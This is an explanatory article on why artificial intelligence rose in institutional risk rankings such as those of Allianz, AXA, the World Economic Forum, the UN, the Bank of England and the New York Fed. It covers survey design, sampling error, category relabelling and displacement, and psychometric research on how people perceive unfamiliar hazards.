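# What drives sudden shifts in how institutions rank AI among their risks

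## Institutional risk rankings and the rise of AI in them

A risk ranking is a published list of risks, ordered by how many survey respondents named each one or by the average severity score respondents gave it. Insurers, international organisations, central banks, professional bodies and consultancies compile these lists, usually every year, by asking executives and specialists which risks worry them most. Between 2024 and 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) climbed in the best-known rankings, in one case by eight places in a year. Possible causes include harm AI has already done, news coverage, new laws, and how organisers run their surveys.

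### Who compiles the rankings and who uses them

AI climbed most steeply in the *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026), the fifteenth edition of a yearly survey by Allianz Commercial, the part of the German insurer Allianz that covers companies. Allianz Commercial questions its customers, brokers and trade organisations, along with its own underwriters, risk consultants and claims experts. Each respondent picks an industry they know well and names up to three risks they consider most important for it. Large companies, with revenue above $500 million, account for 44% of the answers.

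AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026) covers a longer period, the next five to ten years, and concerns harm to society rather than to a business. The French insurer commissions the polling firm Ipsos to survey a representative sample of the public and a panel of experts. In the previous edition, Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), 82% of the experts worked at AXA itself, mostly in risk management. The rest came from AXA's professional networks, mainly in financial services. The expert ranking is therefore close to the view of one industry, and largely of one firm.

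The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) has a wider scope. The Forum, which hosts the yearly Davos meeting, defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's output, population or natural resources. It collected the views of over 1,300 people from universities, business, government, international organisations and civil society. A separate Forum survey asks over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about threats to their own countries. The United Nations (2024) published its first *Global Risk Report*, on 28 risks, and followed it with a second in September 2026. The UN also asks respondents how well prepared multilateral institutions are for each risk. Other regular surveys include the Bank of England's poll of financial firms, the consultancy Gartner's poll of risk executives, and polls of internal auditors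 by their institutes.

A company board can compare a published ranking with its own risk register, the internal list of dangers that managers track, and ask why the two differ. Regulators can read a ranking as a sign of what the firms they supervise are watching. The World Economic Forum says it aims to help decision-makers balance current crises against longer-term priorities, and AXA says it aims to inform prevention and protection. Insurers also have a commercial interest, since they sell cover against many of the risks on their lists. That is a reason to examine how they design the surveys, though it is not evidence that they slant the results.

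The United Nations gives the fullest argument for asking about perceptions of risk. Its report separates them from technical risk assessment and argues that perceptions matter in their own right because they set institutions' priorities and decide which policies win support. Issues that draw less attention also often lose funding, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News article on the second report. A ranking can therefore affect policy and funding even where it measures danger badly.

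### Hazard, perceived risk and rank

Three quantities are easy to confuse when a risk moves up a list, although each can change while the others stay the same. The *hazard* is the actual chance and size of harm. *Perceived risk* is what respondents believe about that harm and how much it worries them. The *rank* is the risk's position after the organisers add up the answers about each risk and sort the risks by their totals.

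Concern about natural catastrophes seems to have fallen further than the hazard itself between the 2025 and 2026 editions of Allianz Commercial's survey. The share of respondents who named them fell from 29% to 21%, and they dropped from third place to fifth. The insurer partly attributes the fall to a quieter hurricane season in 2025. Yet insured losses from catastrophes reached $100 billion for the sixth year running, and one calm season is weak evidence about the next.

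Most rankings of this kind are based on *citation share*, the percentage of respondents who name a given risk, so a risk's rank depends on other risks' shares as well as its own. In the 2026 Allianz survey, 32% of respondents named AI, or roughly 1,070 of 3,338 people. Climate change had a 19% share in both 2025 and 2026 but fell from fifth to sixth because AI overtook it. Insolvency rose from sixteenth to fifteenth even though its share fell from 6% to 5%. Ranks also don't show how far apart risks are. Cyber incidents, in first place, led AI by ten percentage points, while AI led business interruption, in third, by only three.

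The UN gives a similar warning about its own results. According to allAfrica, it cautions that environmental risks that slipped down the list have become less visible, which does not make them less dangerous, and it presents the exercise as a snapshot of perceptions rather than a prediction.

### AI's position in four surveys

In January 2026 Allianz Commercial announced that AI had moved from tenth place to second, the largest rise in that year's ranking. The share of respondents citing AI had more than tripled from 10% in 2025. AI came second in the Americas, in Asia Pacific, and in Africa and the Middle East, and third in Europe. It was among the top three risks for large, mid-sized and smaller companies. Still, close to half of respondents thought AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, while a fifth thought the opposite.

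In the 2025 edition, Allianz Commercial labelled the category "New technologies" and gave the risk impact of AI as an example. In 2026 it changed the label to "Artificial intelligence", with examples such as liability and misinformation. Respondents were therefore answering slightly different questions in the two years, and part of the rise from 10% to 32% may be due to the new wording.

AXA's experts moved AI up later, ranking "AI and Big Data" fourth in both 2024 and 2025 (Atlas Magazine, 2025) and first in October 2026. It displaced climate change, which had led every edition since 2018 except 2020's. According to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), 54% of the experts who put AI among their top risks thought it was emerging rapidly, and only 9% thought public authorities were well prepared for it. Among the public, AI rose from seventh to second, and climate change stayed first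 in every age group.

Survey organisers often collect answers months before publishing them, so the collection dates matter when comparing results. AI's rank had not changed among AXA's experts when Ipsos questioned them in May and June 2025, but it had changed a lot among Allianz's respondents by October and November. These results are consistent with a shift in opinion during the second half of 2025, but they cannot establish one, because the two insurers ask different people about different periods, and a risk can be cited more often for some time before it rises in the ranking.

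Respondents to a single World Economic Forum survey ranked AI very differently depending on the question and time horizon. When they chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" entered the top ten in eighth place, with 4% of respondents, or only about fifty people. When they scored the severity of 33 risks, AI came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, which the Forum notes is the largest rise of any risk between the two horizons.

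The World Economic Forum offers two possible reasons why AI ranked only 30th over the two-year horizon. Respondents may see AI's harms as still distant, or they may count them under other headings, such as armed conflict or misinformation, which ranked second over the same period. If they count them elsewhere, AI's low rank reflects how the Forum divides its list and understates how much AI worries respondents in the near term.

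AI and frontier technology ranked 17th of 28 risks in the first UN survey. The scores, which combine perceived likelihood and severity, ranged from 23.4 to 37.2, but only 2.2 points separated tenth place from twentieth, so small changes of opinion could move a risk several places. The United Nations reports that concern about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power they might bring, rose sharply in the second survey. AI entered the top ten in Europe and North America. In 2024 it was already in the top ten in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and in North Africa and Western Asia. Respondents had little confidence in the institutions that would have to respond, and Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that AI ranked 24th of 28 for preparedness.

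| Survey and date of publication | Respondents | Fieldwork | AI's earlier position | AI's latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz Commercial, January 2026 | 3,338 in 97 countries and territories | October–November 2025 | 10th (10%) in 2025 | 2nd (32%) |
| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | 1,302 (1,105 for the severity scores) | 12 August–22 September 2025 | Outside the top ten for the year ahead; 6th over ten years | 8th for the year ahead; 30th over two years; 5th over ten |
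| United Nations, September 2026 | 1,300 in 155 countries | No dates in the UN's summary; first edition 2024 | 17th of 28 in the first edition | "Rose sharply"; top ten in Europe and North America |
| AXA, experts, October 2026 | 4,345 in 62 countries and regions | No dates in AXA's summary; previous edition 14 May–19 June 2025 | 4th in 2025 | 1st |
| AXA, public, October 2026 | 24,000 in 19 countries | As for the experts | 7th in 2025 | 2nd |

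### Three accounts of the rise

The simplest explanation is that AI rose in the rankings because it became more hazardous. Companies put AI into their operations, some systems fail or expose their owners to lawsuits, and the people who answer risk surveys see the consequences before most others do. Allianz's chief economist, Ludovic Subran, argues roughly this in Allianz Commercial's announcement, saying that companies often adopt AI faster than governance, regulation and staff can keep up, and that new liabilities are appearing around automated decisions and biased models. If this explanation is right, AI's rank should follow losses, including those in insurers' claims records. It should also be higher in industries that rely more on AI, since they have more to lose. Executives may also foresee harm that has not yet happened, in which case AI's rank would rise before losses do, but the losses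 would have to come eventually for the explanation to hold.

On the news account, respondents name the risks that come readily to mind, which psychologists call *salient*, and heavy press coverage makes AI salient whether or not it has harmed anyone in their industry. AI's rank should then track the volume of coverage, rise at about the same time in industries with very different exposure to AI, and fall when coverage declines. Between the two UN surveys, for example, biorisks and new pandemics lost more perceived importance than any other risk, which the United Nations links to a shift of attention six years after Covid-19. That decline fits the news account, but it would also fit a reasonable judgement that the immediate danger had passed.

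The regulation account attributes shifts in AI's rank to companies' legal duties. An executive who must comply with a new AI rule, or disclose AI risks in a filing to investors, has a reason to name AI as a risk even if no system has failed and the press has not covered the subject. If this account is right, AI's rank should shift around the dates when governments announce rules or bring them into force, and it should differ by jurisdiction.

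The Allianz results allow a first, rough comparison of the accounts. AI is among the top five concerns in almost every industry that Allianz Commercial analyses, as the news account predicts. The hazard account also fits this pattern if AI has spread through nearly all industries at once. AI's rank varies more by country. It came first in Australia, Brazil and Colombia, and fourth in the United States. Within the European Union, whose members share a product liability directive that now covers AI and software, it came second in Portugal, fourth in Italy, fifth in Spain and eighth in France. EU-wide law alone would not easily explain that spread. But Allianz lists any country with at least 15 respondents, and in a sample of 15 one person's choice shifts a citation share by almost seven percentage points, so the country ranks are weak evidence for or against any account.

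All three explanations can be true at once. An AI failure that costs a company money may attract reporters, the reporting may prompt legislators to act, and the resulting rule may put AI on the agenda of boards whose companies never suffered such a loss. A single year's ranking cannot separate these causes. Cases where they don't occur together are more useful, such as losses that receive little coverage, coverage without losses, or a rule that applies in one country but not in its neighbour. Survey dates also rule out some causes. No event after November 2025 can explain AI's second place in the Allianz ranking, and none after 22 September 2025 can have influenced the answers that the World Economic Forum published the following January.

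## How survey answers become a rank

Survey organisers make choices at every stage of turning respondents' opinions into a published ranking. They word the question and either offer a fixed list of risks, called a *prompted list*, or let respondents write their own answers. They collect answers for a few weeks, a period called *fieldwork*. If respondents wrote their own answers, staff sort them into categories. The organisers then count the answers for each risk and rank the risks by count.

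### The arithmetic

A risk's citation share is p = n/N, where n is the number of respondents who named the risk and N is the number who answered the question. Its rank is one plus the number of risks with a larger share.

Because the N respondents are a sample, p would differ slightly if other people had answered. The standard error, √(p(1−p)/N), gives the typical size of that variation. For AI in the 2026 Allianz survey, with p = 0.32 and N = 3,338, it is 0.8 of a percentage point, so sampling variation cannot explain a rise of 22 points. AI's lead of three points over business interruption is less certain, because the standard error of the gap is about 1.1 points if naming one risk makes a respondent neither more nor less likely to name the other. The formula also assumes a random sample, but Allianz's respondents chose to reply, and no formula corrects for the views of those who didn't.

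How many places a risk climbs when it gains a percentage point depends on how close together the shares are. In the 2025 Allianz list, natural catastrophes were third with 29% and climate change fifth with 19%, so ten points covered two places. Further down, AI (then under "New technologies") was tenth with 10% and insolvency sixteenth with 6%, so four points covered six places. A four-point gain would have lifted the sixteenth risk to about tenth, but it might not have moved the fifth at all.

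The new label could have affected AI's position in 2026. Cyber incidents had 42% and business interruption 29%, so any share between 30% and 41% would have put AI second. If the new wording added four points, AI would have been third at best without it. But with the other shares held fixed, AI would have missed the top four without the new wording only if that wording had added at least 12 points, more than half of the rise.

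### The Bank of England's survey, firm by firm

The Bank of England is one of the few survey organisers that publish enough detail for a reader to redo the count. Twice a year it asks financial firms and some large companies about threats to the UK financial system, and its *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026) give shares for every category over eight rounds. Respondents, usually executives in charge of risk management or treasury, list in their own words the five risks that would do the system most damage if they happened, starting with the worst. Bank staff then assign each answer to one of 26 categories, and every firm counts equally, whatever its size.

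The firm counts for AI in the table below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of firms that answered. The ranks use the definition above and exclude the Bank's "other" category.

| Round | Firms answering | Firms naming AI | Citation share | Standard error (points) | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 H2 | 65 | 0 | 0% | – | – |
| 2023 H1 | 72 | 0 | 0% | – | – |
| 2023 H2 | 56 | 4 | 7% | 3.4 | 15th= |
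| 2024 H1 | 66 | 9 | 14% | 4.2 | 10th= |
| 2024 H2 | 55 | 8 | 15% | 4.8 | 10th= |
| 2025 H1 | 55 | 9 | 16% | 5.0 | 8th= |
| 2025 H2 | 59 | 12 | 20% | 5.2 | 7th |
| 2026 H1 | 57 | 18 | 32% | 6.2 | 6th |

AI's largest rise in share produced one of its smallest moves in rank. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, five more firms named AI and it climbed five places, because many other risks had shares between 7% and 14%. In early 2026, six more firms named it but it climbed only one place, because the next risks above it had been at 36%. In the same round, seven more firms named UK political risk, which raised its share from 3% to 16% and moved it up eight places, from joint seventeenth to joint ninth. A reader who saw only the ranks would conclude that political risk had surged and AI had barely moved, although the two gained similar numbers of firms.

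The share of firms naming AI can rise even when the number doesn't. Nine firms named AI in the first half of 2024 and eight in the second, but the share rose from 14% to 15% because 11 fewer firms answered.

Even the way an institution numbers ties can affect AI's rank. The Bank lists two risks as joint third, operational risk as fourth and AI as fifth. Under the usual convention, the two tied risks would take up third and fourth place, so operational risk would be fifth and AI sixth. A headline that AI had "entered the top five" would be true only because of how the Bank numbers ties.

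The latest rise, from 20% to 32% of firms, could well be noise. The difference is 11.2 points, with a standard error of 8.1 if the two rounds are treated as separate random samples. Two samples from an unchanged population would differ by at least that much, 1.4 standard errors, about one time in six. On the same test, the rise over the whole period is too large to be noise. The count went from four firms of 56 in late 2023 to 18 of 57, a gain of 24 points, or about three and a half standard errors.

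The two rounds probably overlap, however. The response rates, 67% and 66%, imply that the Bank approached about 88 firms in summer 2025 and 86 in early 2026. If these were mostly the same firms, at least 28 or so must have answered both times, and probably many more did. With a repeated panel, the evidence for a real rise comes from the firms that changed their answer. Suppose the same firms answered both times, and six added AI while none dropped it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only once in 32 times, so the rise would look real. If instead ten added AI and four dropped it, the net gain would be the same, but chance would produce a result at least that lopsided a little under one time in five. Only the Bank can tell which case is closer to the truth, because it promises in its questionnaire (Bank of England, 2025) not to share individual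 responses outside the Bank.

Firms may also name a risk more often without thinking it the worst. In summer 2025 two firms put AI first among their five risks, and in early 2026 only one did. The Bank also asks which of the five would be hardest for the firm to manage and which are most likely to happen, and counts each firm's top three for each question. AI was in the top three for 11% of firms on difficulty and 14% on likelihood. By the definition used here, AI came sixth or joint sixth on all four measures, with shares from 2% to 32%.

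### Sorting the answers

The Bank's respondents answer in free text, so AI's rise in its survey cannot come from a new or reworded option on a list. That makes the Bank's series a useful check on the Allianz result, where the wording did change. But free text adds a different source of distortion, because someone has to interpret each answer and the Bank allows only one category per answer. In early 2026, firms' concerns about AI included overstretched share prices of AI companies and job losses leading to high unemployment. A worry about a crash in AI shares could reasonably go under AI or under "financial market disruption", which 47% of firms cited. A worry about unemployment could go under a UK downturn.

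The Bank of England adjusts its survey categories over time and regroups old answers to match, which keeps the series comparable but can change past shares. Most of the revisions are small. *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2025), published that October, put cyberattack ahead of geopolitical risk by 86% to 85%. The April 2026 edition gives both 85% for the same round, so a difference of one firm turned a first place into a tie. A larger revision raised the share citing a global or overseas downturn in the second half of 2023 from 16% to 23%, or by about four firms. AI's shares are the same in both editions, which is some reassurance that regrouping did not create its rise.

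### Displacement

A respondent who can name only a few risks must leave one out to make room for another. *Displacement* is a risk's fall in a ranking for that reason. It matters most where respondents use all their choices, and respondents to the Bank's survey nearly do. Each firm may name five risks, so the shares of all the categories can add up to at most 500%. They added up to about 482% in the second half of 2025 and 486% in the first half of 2026. Blank lines and firms that gave two answers in the same category can account for the rest.

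With so few spare lines on which to list risks, when one risk gains share, others almost always lose it. In early 2026 geopolitical risk gained 10 points, AI 11 and UK political risk 12. Over the same six months the risk of a UK downturn lost nine points, that of a global downturn six and inflation about five. Some firms may have become less worried about recession while others were just as worried but had no line left to list it, and the published shares would look the same in both cases.

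Respondents can also drop one risk before they name another in its place. In late 2022, 72% of the Bank's respondents named inflation, and in early 2026, 2% did. That freed about seven lines on every ten questionnaires, and AI, named by 32%, filled the equivalent of a little over three. AI would probably have climbed more slowly if inflation, which had been joint second on the list, had stayed there.

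The limit is tighter in the Allianz survey. If respondents used all three of their choices in both years, AI's extra 22 points had to come out of other categories. Natural catastrophes lost eight points, and the quiet hurricane season may not be the only reason, since some respondents may have chosen AI instead. A share also means little without knowing how many choices each respondent had. AI had 32% in both surveys, but it came second at Allianz, where respondents had three choices, and sixth at the Bank, where they had five and used most of them on the same few risks.

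Surveys that ask for a score do not have this problem in the same form. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's severity question rate each risk separately, so they can raise AI's score without lowering any other risk's.

### One AI category, or four, or none

Organisers also decide how finely to divide the subject. If they merge two risks into one category, its share is at least the larger of the two original shares and at most their sum, which it reaches only if nobody named both. Suppose 20% of respondents name "AI errors" and 15% name "AI regulation". A single "AI" category would get between 20% and 35%, enough for anywhere from fifth to second place in the 2026 Allianz list. Splitting a category gives each part a share no larger than the whole, but AI items can still fill the top of a list if worry is high enough. Gartner's list for the third quarter of 2026 has four AI items in its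 top five. This is strong evidence that risk executives are concerned about AI, but it does not amount to four separate warnings, and the list is not comparable with a survey that has only one AI category.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' survey puts AI inside a wider category, "digital disruption". Auditors who choose it may have in mind AI, the replacement of old computer systems, or a new competitor with a better app. A rise in the category is consistent with growing concern about AI, but there is no way to tell how much of the rise is due to AI. Allianz's old label, "New technologies", had the same problem. Allianz replaced it with a narrower label, which on its own should have lowered the share of respondents choosing it, since anyone worried about AI could have chosen the old category too. But a label that names AI may also remind people of it, which would raise the share. The net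 effect could be in either direction, and it remains unknown without a test in which half the respondents see each label.

The New York Fed's survey of financial-market professionals, published in the Federal Reserve's twice-yearly financial stability report, shows how regrouping answers can make a leading risk drop off the list. Global trade was the most-cited concern in spring 2025, but the autumn survey no longer listed it separately, Schroeder reported for Reuters that November. In the autumn, 61% of respondents cited "policy uncertainty", a heading that covered trade, central bank independence and the availability of economic data. The Federal Reserve's account of the autumn survey, *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, describes policy uncertainty as the most-cited risk in both rounds, apparently by counting the spring's answers about trade under the new heading. Concern about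 trade had eased somewhat, according to Schroeder, but the relabelling would have removed trade from the top of the list even if concern had stayed the same.

### What the question asks, and when

The Bank of England asks which risks would have the greatest impact *if they materialised*, so a firm could name AI while thinking an AI-driven crisis improbable. The Bank asks about likelihood separately, and there AI's share rose from 5% to 14% in early 2026, or from three firms to eight, so more firms also saw AI as a likely risk. The New York Fed's question has a similar "if realized" clause but sets a horizon of 12 to 18 months. A short horizon should favour risks with an obvious trigger, such as a fall in share prices, over slow ones. The gap between AI's two severity ranks at the World Economic Forum shows how much the horizon can matter.

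Fieldwork dates can matter as much as wording. The Bank of Canada's *Financial System Survey Highlights* (2026) reports that 54 senior risk specialists answered its yearly survey between 23 February and 13 March 2026. War broke out in the Middle East on 28 February, and the answers reflect the market turmoil that followed. The Bank of England had closed its own fieldwork on 16 February, so the war did not contribute to its record 95% for geopolitical risk. The New York Fed questioned its contacts in March and April, and they put an oil shock near the top of their list. Treating all three surveys as "early 2026" would mix answers given before the war with answers given after it began.

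### Twenty people and a jump to 87%

The New York Fed's results for AI look more dramatic than the Bank of England's, but they come from far fewer people. Its staff question 20 to 23 contacts at securities dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms.

| Fieldwork | Contacts | Contacts naming AI | Share | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | 22 | 2 | 9% | – |
| September–October 2025 | 23 | 7 | 30% | 5th |
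| March–April 2026 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 3rd |
| September–October 2026 | 23 (inferred) | 20 | 87% | 1st |

The 9% comes from the investor news service Longport, a weak source, though the figure does correspond to a whole number of people. The 30% comes from *Fed survey*, a notice from Wisconsin's accountancy institute, WICPA, and the 2025 and spring 2026 ranks come from Newsquawk's *Fed survey respondents put geopolitical risks in top spot in spring 2026* (2026). International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) gives 87% for the latest round, against 50% in the spring. The number of contacts is inferred from the other shares in *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, a Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) article, which reports that 52% cited a broad fall in risky assets, 48% higher long-term interest rates and 43% cyberattacks. Together with the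 87%, these shares fit 12, 11, 10 and 20 people out of 23.

In a group of 20, each person accounts for five percentage points, and a share of 50% has a standard error of 11 points. The rise from 30% to 50% was about 1.3 standard errors, which would mean little on its own. The rise from 50% to 87% was about 2.8 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance even in so small a group. But the staff choose whom to approach, so the result describes their contacts and is weaker evidence about financiers in general.

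Other risks jump in this survey too. *US Fed survey finds surge in market practitioners' concerns over AI* (Roland, 2025) reports that the share of respondents citing higher long-term interest rates rose from 9% to 43% in one round, or from two people to ten. That was a larger jump than AI's in the same round and close to AI's 37-point rise a year later. Large swings are normal when so few people answer, so a reader who saw only the AI figures might attribute to AI itself a change that is partly due to the small number of respondents.

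The meaning of "AI" also widened from round to round. In autumn 2025 the contacts mostly feared that investors would lose faith in AI and share prices would fall. By spring 2026, the Federal Reserve reports, they also worried about borrowing to pay for AI investment and a weaker job market. According to the Hong Kong newspaper, the autumn 2026 answers included AI-driven cyberattacks, complicated ways of financing AI projects, and slower profit growth at AI companies. Each addition gives more respondents a reason to mention AI. It also blurs the categories, because some of the people who named AI were worried about a market fall or a cyberattack, which were also separate categories.

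The AI risk that financiers report is therefore largely a risk to asset prices and credit. Allianz's respondents were choosing a risk for a particular industry, and the examples in their AI category were liability and misinformation. AI has risen in both surveys, but largely for different reasons. This weakens any inference that one underlying hazard is pushing up both rankings. It also means a fall in the price of AI shares could reshape the Fed's list and leave Allianz's much as it was.

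The risk that respondents cite most often may not be the one they consider most severe. In both the autumn 2025 and spring 2026 surveys, they thought a successful cyberattack could have the most severe consequences, though it wasn't among the risks they cited most in the spring. In autumn 2026, when they cited AI most often, they thought cyberattacks and the sustainability of government debt could be the most severe risks, according to *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

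### Who answers, and who pays

A ranking can change without anybody changing their mind if different people answer. The overall share of respondents naming a risk is a weighted average of the shares within each group. Suppose 40% of brokers and 20% of customers name AI each year. If brokers make up a third of the sample, the overall share is about 27%. If they make up half the next year, it rises to 30%, which could move AI up a place or two where several risks have similar shares. The organisers can guard against this by weighting groups to a fixed mix, or by publishing results for people who answered in both years. The Bank of England's equal weighting prevents a few large firms from dominating, but it doesn't hold the mix of banks, insurers and hedge funds steady between rounds.

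The mix of respondents also sets the general level of concern. AXA's experts, most of them its own staff, are likely to think about liability and what they can insure, while the New York Fed's contacts trade securities for a living and think about prices. Rankings from two surveys therefore often differ because the respondents work in different professions. Only changes within one survey, among similar respondents, come close to measuring a change of opinion.

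Survey sponsors have a commercial interest in alarming results, so they may overstate risk. The usual reply is that the sponsor and method stay the same every year, so any slant does too, and it cancels when one year's share is subtracted from the next. A sponsor that always overstated risk by five points would still report the right change.

That reply is sound only if b stays constant, and it may not, for two reasons. Allianz Commercial altered the AI category in the same year as the jump. A sponsor's interest in a subject can also grow. An insurer that has begun to sell AI cover has more reason to place AI prominently among the survey's answer options than it had three years earlier, when it had no such product. The slant would then grow with the market, and the published rise would include that growth.

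The central banks' surveys ease this worry somewhat, because the Bank of England and the New York Fed sell neither insurance nor consulting, and both publish the results as respondents' views, not their own. The number of respondents naming AI rose from zero to 18 firms in the Bank of England's survey and from two people to 20 in the New York Fed's. The timing and the meaning of "AI" differ from those in Allianz's survey, but a sponsor's sales interest cannot have produced these increases. It could still have inflated the jump in a commercial survey, most easily in the press release, where the sponsor chooses which of several rankings to put in the headline.

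## How people judge risks they have little experience of

Survey design explains part of AI's rise, but firms also began to name AI unprompted in their answers to the Bank of England. Most executives have lived through recessions, fires and failed suppliers. Far fewer are likely to have dealt with a serious AI failure, so most must judge that risk with little experience. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, mostly with a method called the *psychometric paradigm*. They ask people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable or frightening each one seems, and use the ratings to explain why some hazards worry people more than others.

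### Thirty hazards and nine scales

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the founding study in 1978, using 76 participants from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, in Oregon. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013, keeping the original wording wherever they could. Both groups judged the same 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, swimming, vaccinations and food colouring.

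Some participants judged only the benefits of each item and the others only its risk, which the instructions described as the risk of dying. They ranked the 30 items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant "twice as risky". Everyone then said whether each item's current risk was acceptable, could be higher or had to be lower, and by what factor.

Finally, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

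- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

### From nine ratings to two dimensions

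Ratings on many of these scales are correlated. In the 2013 data, the more involuntary a hazard seemed, the less controllable it seemed, with a correlation of 0.80. *Factor analysis* replaces the nine scales with a few combined ones. It uses the correlations between every pair of scales to find the weighted mix of all nine that accounts for as much of the variation between hazards as possible. It then finds a second mix, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and continues until little variation is left.

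Each of these mixes is a *factor*, and a scale's correlation with a factor is its *loading*. The share of the variation that a factor accounts for is the average of its nine squared loadings. In 2013 the first two factors accounted for 47% and 37%, so two numbers per hazard kept 84% of the variation in the nine ratings. A third factor would have added only 6%.

The table gives the loadings from both studies, with signs arranged so that a positive number means more of the quality named.

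| Quality of the hazard | 1978, factor 1 | 1978, factor 2 | 2013, factor 1 ("unknown") | 2013, factor 2 ("dread") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
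| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Researchers name each factor by looking at which scales load heavily on it. In 2013 one factor grouped hazards that seemed new, delayed and poorly understood, and the other grouped those that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and dreadful. Psychologists call these dimensions *unknown risk* and *dread risk*. The 1978 result was less clear, because eight of the nine qualities loaded on the first factor and only fatality was clearly separate. Fischhoff and his colleagues called their two factors "technological risk" and "severity", and the present division emerged in the same team's later studies.

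### What a hazard's position predicts

A hazard's scores on the two factors place it on a map. In *Perception of risk* (1987), a review article in *Science*, Slovic reported that lay people's attitudes to a hazard depended most on its dread score. The higher the score, the riskier people thought the hazard was, and the more they wanted its risk reduced and strictly regulated.

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that two factors, how dreaded a hazard is and how unknown it is, together accounted for 60% of the differences in perceived risk between 30 hazards. The hazards' average risk scores ranged from 17 to 77. Each step up the dread axis added about 4.4 points, while each step up the unknown axis subtracted about 4.5, because many of the hazards that people rated riskiest, such as handguns and smoking, are familiar.

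That makes it less obvious that people would worry about AI because it is new. But when Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed all nine scales together, newer hazards were rated riskier, other things being equal. Such estimates are unstable with 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, so the evidence is weak both for and against an effect of newness.

The link between perceived risk and demand for action has held up less well. In 1978 the hazards people thought riskiest were also the ones they most wanted made safer, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups of participants. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet participants on average considered their current risk about acceptable. Over the same period, the share of judgements that a hazard "should be safer" fell from 50% to 26%. Fox-Glassman and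 Weber think this is mainly because many of the hazards became safer, although the two samples also differed. An executive who puts AI near the top of a list of risks may therefore not want new rules on it.

### Why small accidents can cause great alarm

Slovic's 1987 article also explains why the number of deaths is a poor guide to how much an accident alarms people. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because the public believes it understands trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor can cause far more, because people see it as a sign that the technology is less well controlled than they had thought and that worse may follow. Slovic called this an accident's *signal value*. His example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in the United States, which killed nobody but led to stricter regulation,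 stronger public opposition and heavy costs for the whole nuclear industry. Signal value was highest for accidents involving hazards that scored high on both dread and unknown risk.

Strong alarm at a single accident can be reasonable when a technology is new. If a railway has had 200 serious accidents in 100 years, one more raises the estimated rate by half a percent, from 2.00 to 2.01 a year. If a new technology has had one accident in five years, a second doubles the estimate. The alarm becomes excessive only if people also exaggerate the damage a typical accident does, or treat two unrelated failures as one trend.

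If AI has high signal value, a minor AI failure could increase concern about AI more than a larger loss from fire or theft would increase concern about those risks, and AI could climb a ranking well before insurers see many claims. News coverage could add to the effect. According to *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015), the public and the media are very likely to discuss hazards that rank high on both dimensions. But the effect should weaken over time, because people learn less from each new incident once they have a longer record to compare it with.

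### Experts, lay people and death statistics

Respondents to risk surveys are usually professionals, so it matters whether experts judge hazards the way the public does. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) compared 15 professionals in risk assessment with three lay groups: students, League of Women Voters members, and business and professional members of the Active Club, a service organisation. For 25 of the 30 hazards, they also compared the groups' risk ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths.

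| Group | Correlation between perceived risk and annual deaths | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.92 | 85% |
| League of Women Voters | 0.62 | 38% |
| Active Club | 0.56 | 31% |
| Students | 0.50 | 25% |

The right-hand column is the square of the correlation. Experts seem to have equated risk with annual deaths, and their ratings had no relation to any of the nine qualities. Lay people used a broader idea of risk. The researchers predicted the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly (multiple correlation 0.95) from four things: the number of deaths people expected in a normal year, how many times worse they thought a disastrous year would be, how much they dreaded the hazard, and how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal.

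Nuclear power divided the groups most clearly. League members and students ranked it the riskiest of all 30 items, Active Club members ranked it eighth, and the experts judged it much less risky than the lay groups did. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The main official study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. The disagreement was mostly about rare disasters, so statistics on normal years could not have settled it, and experts' estimates of disasters were based on models rather than experience.

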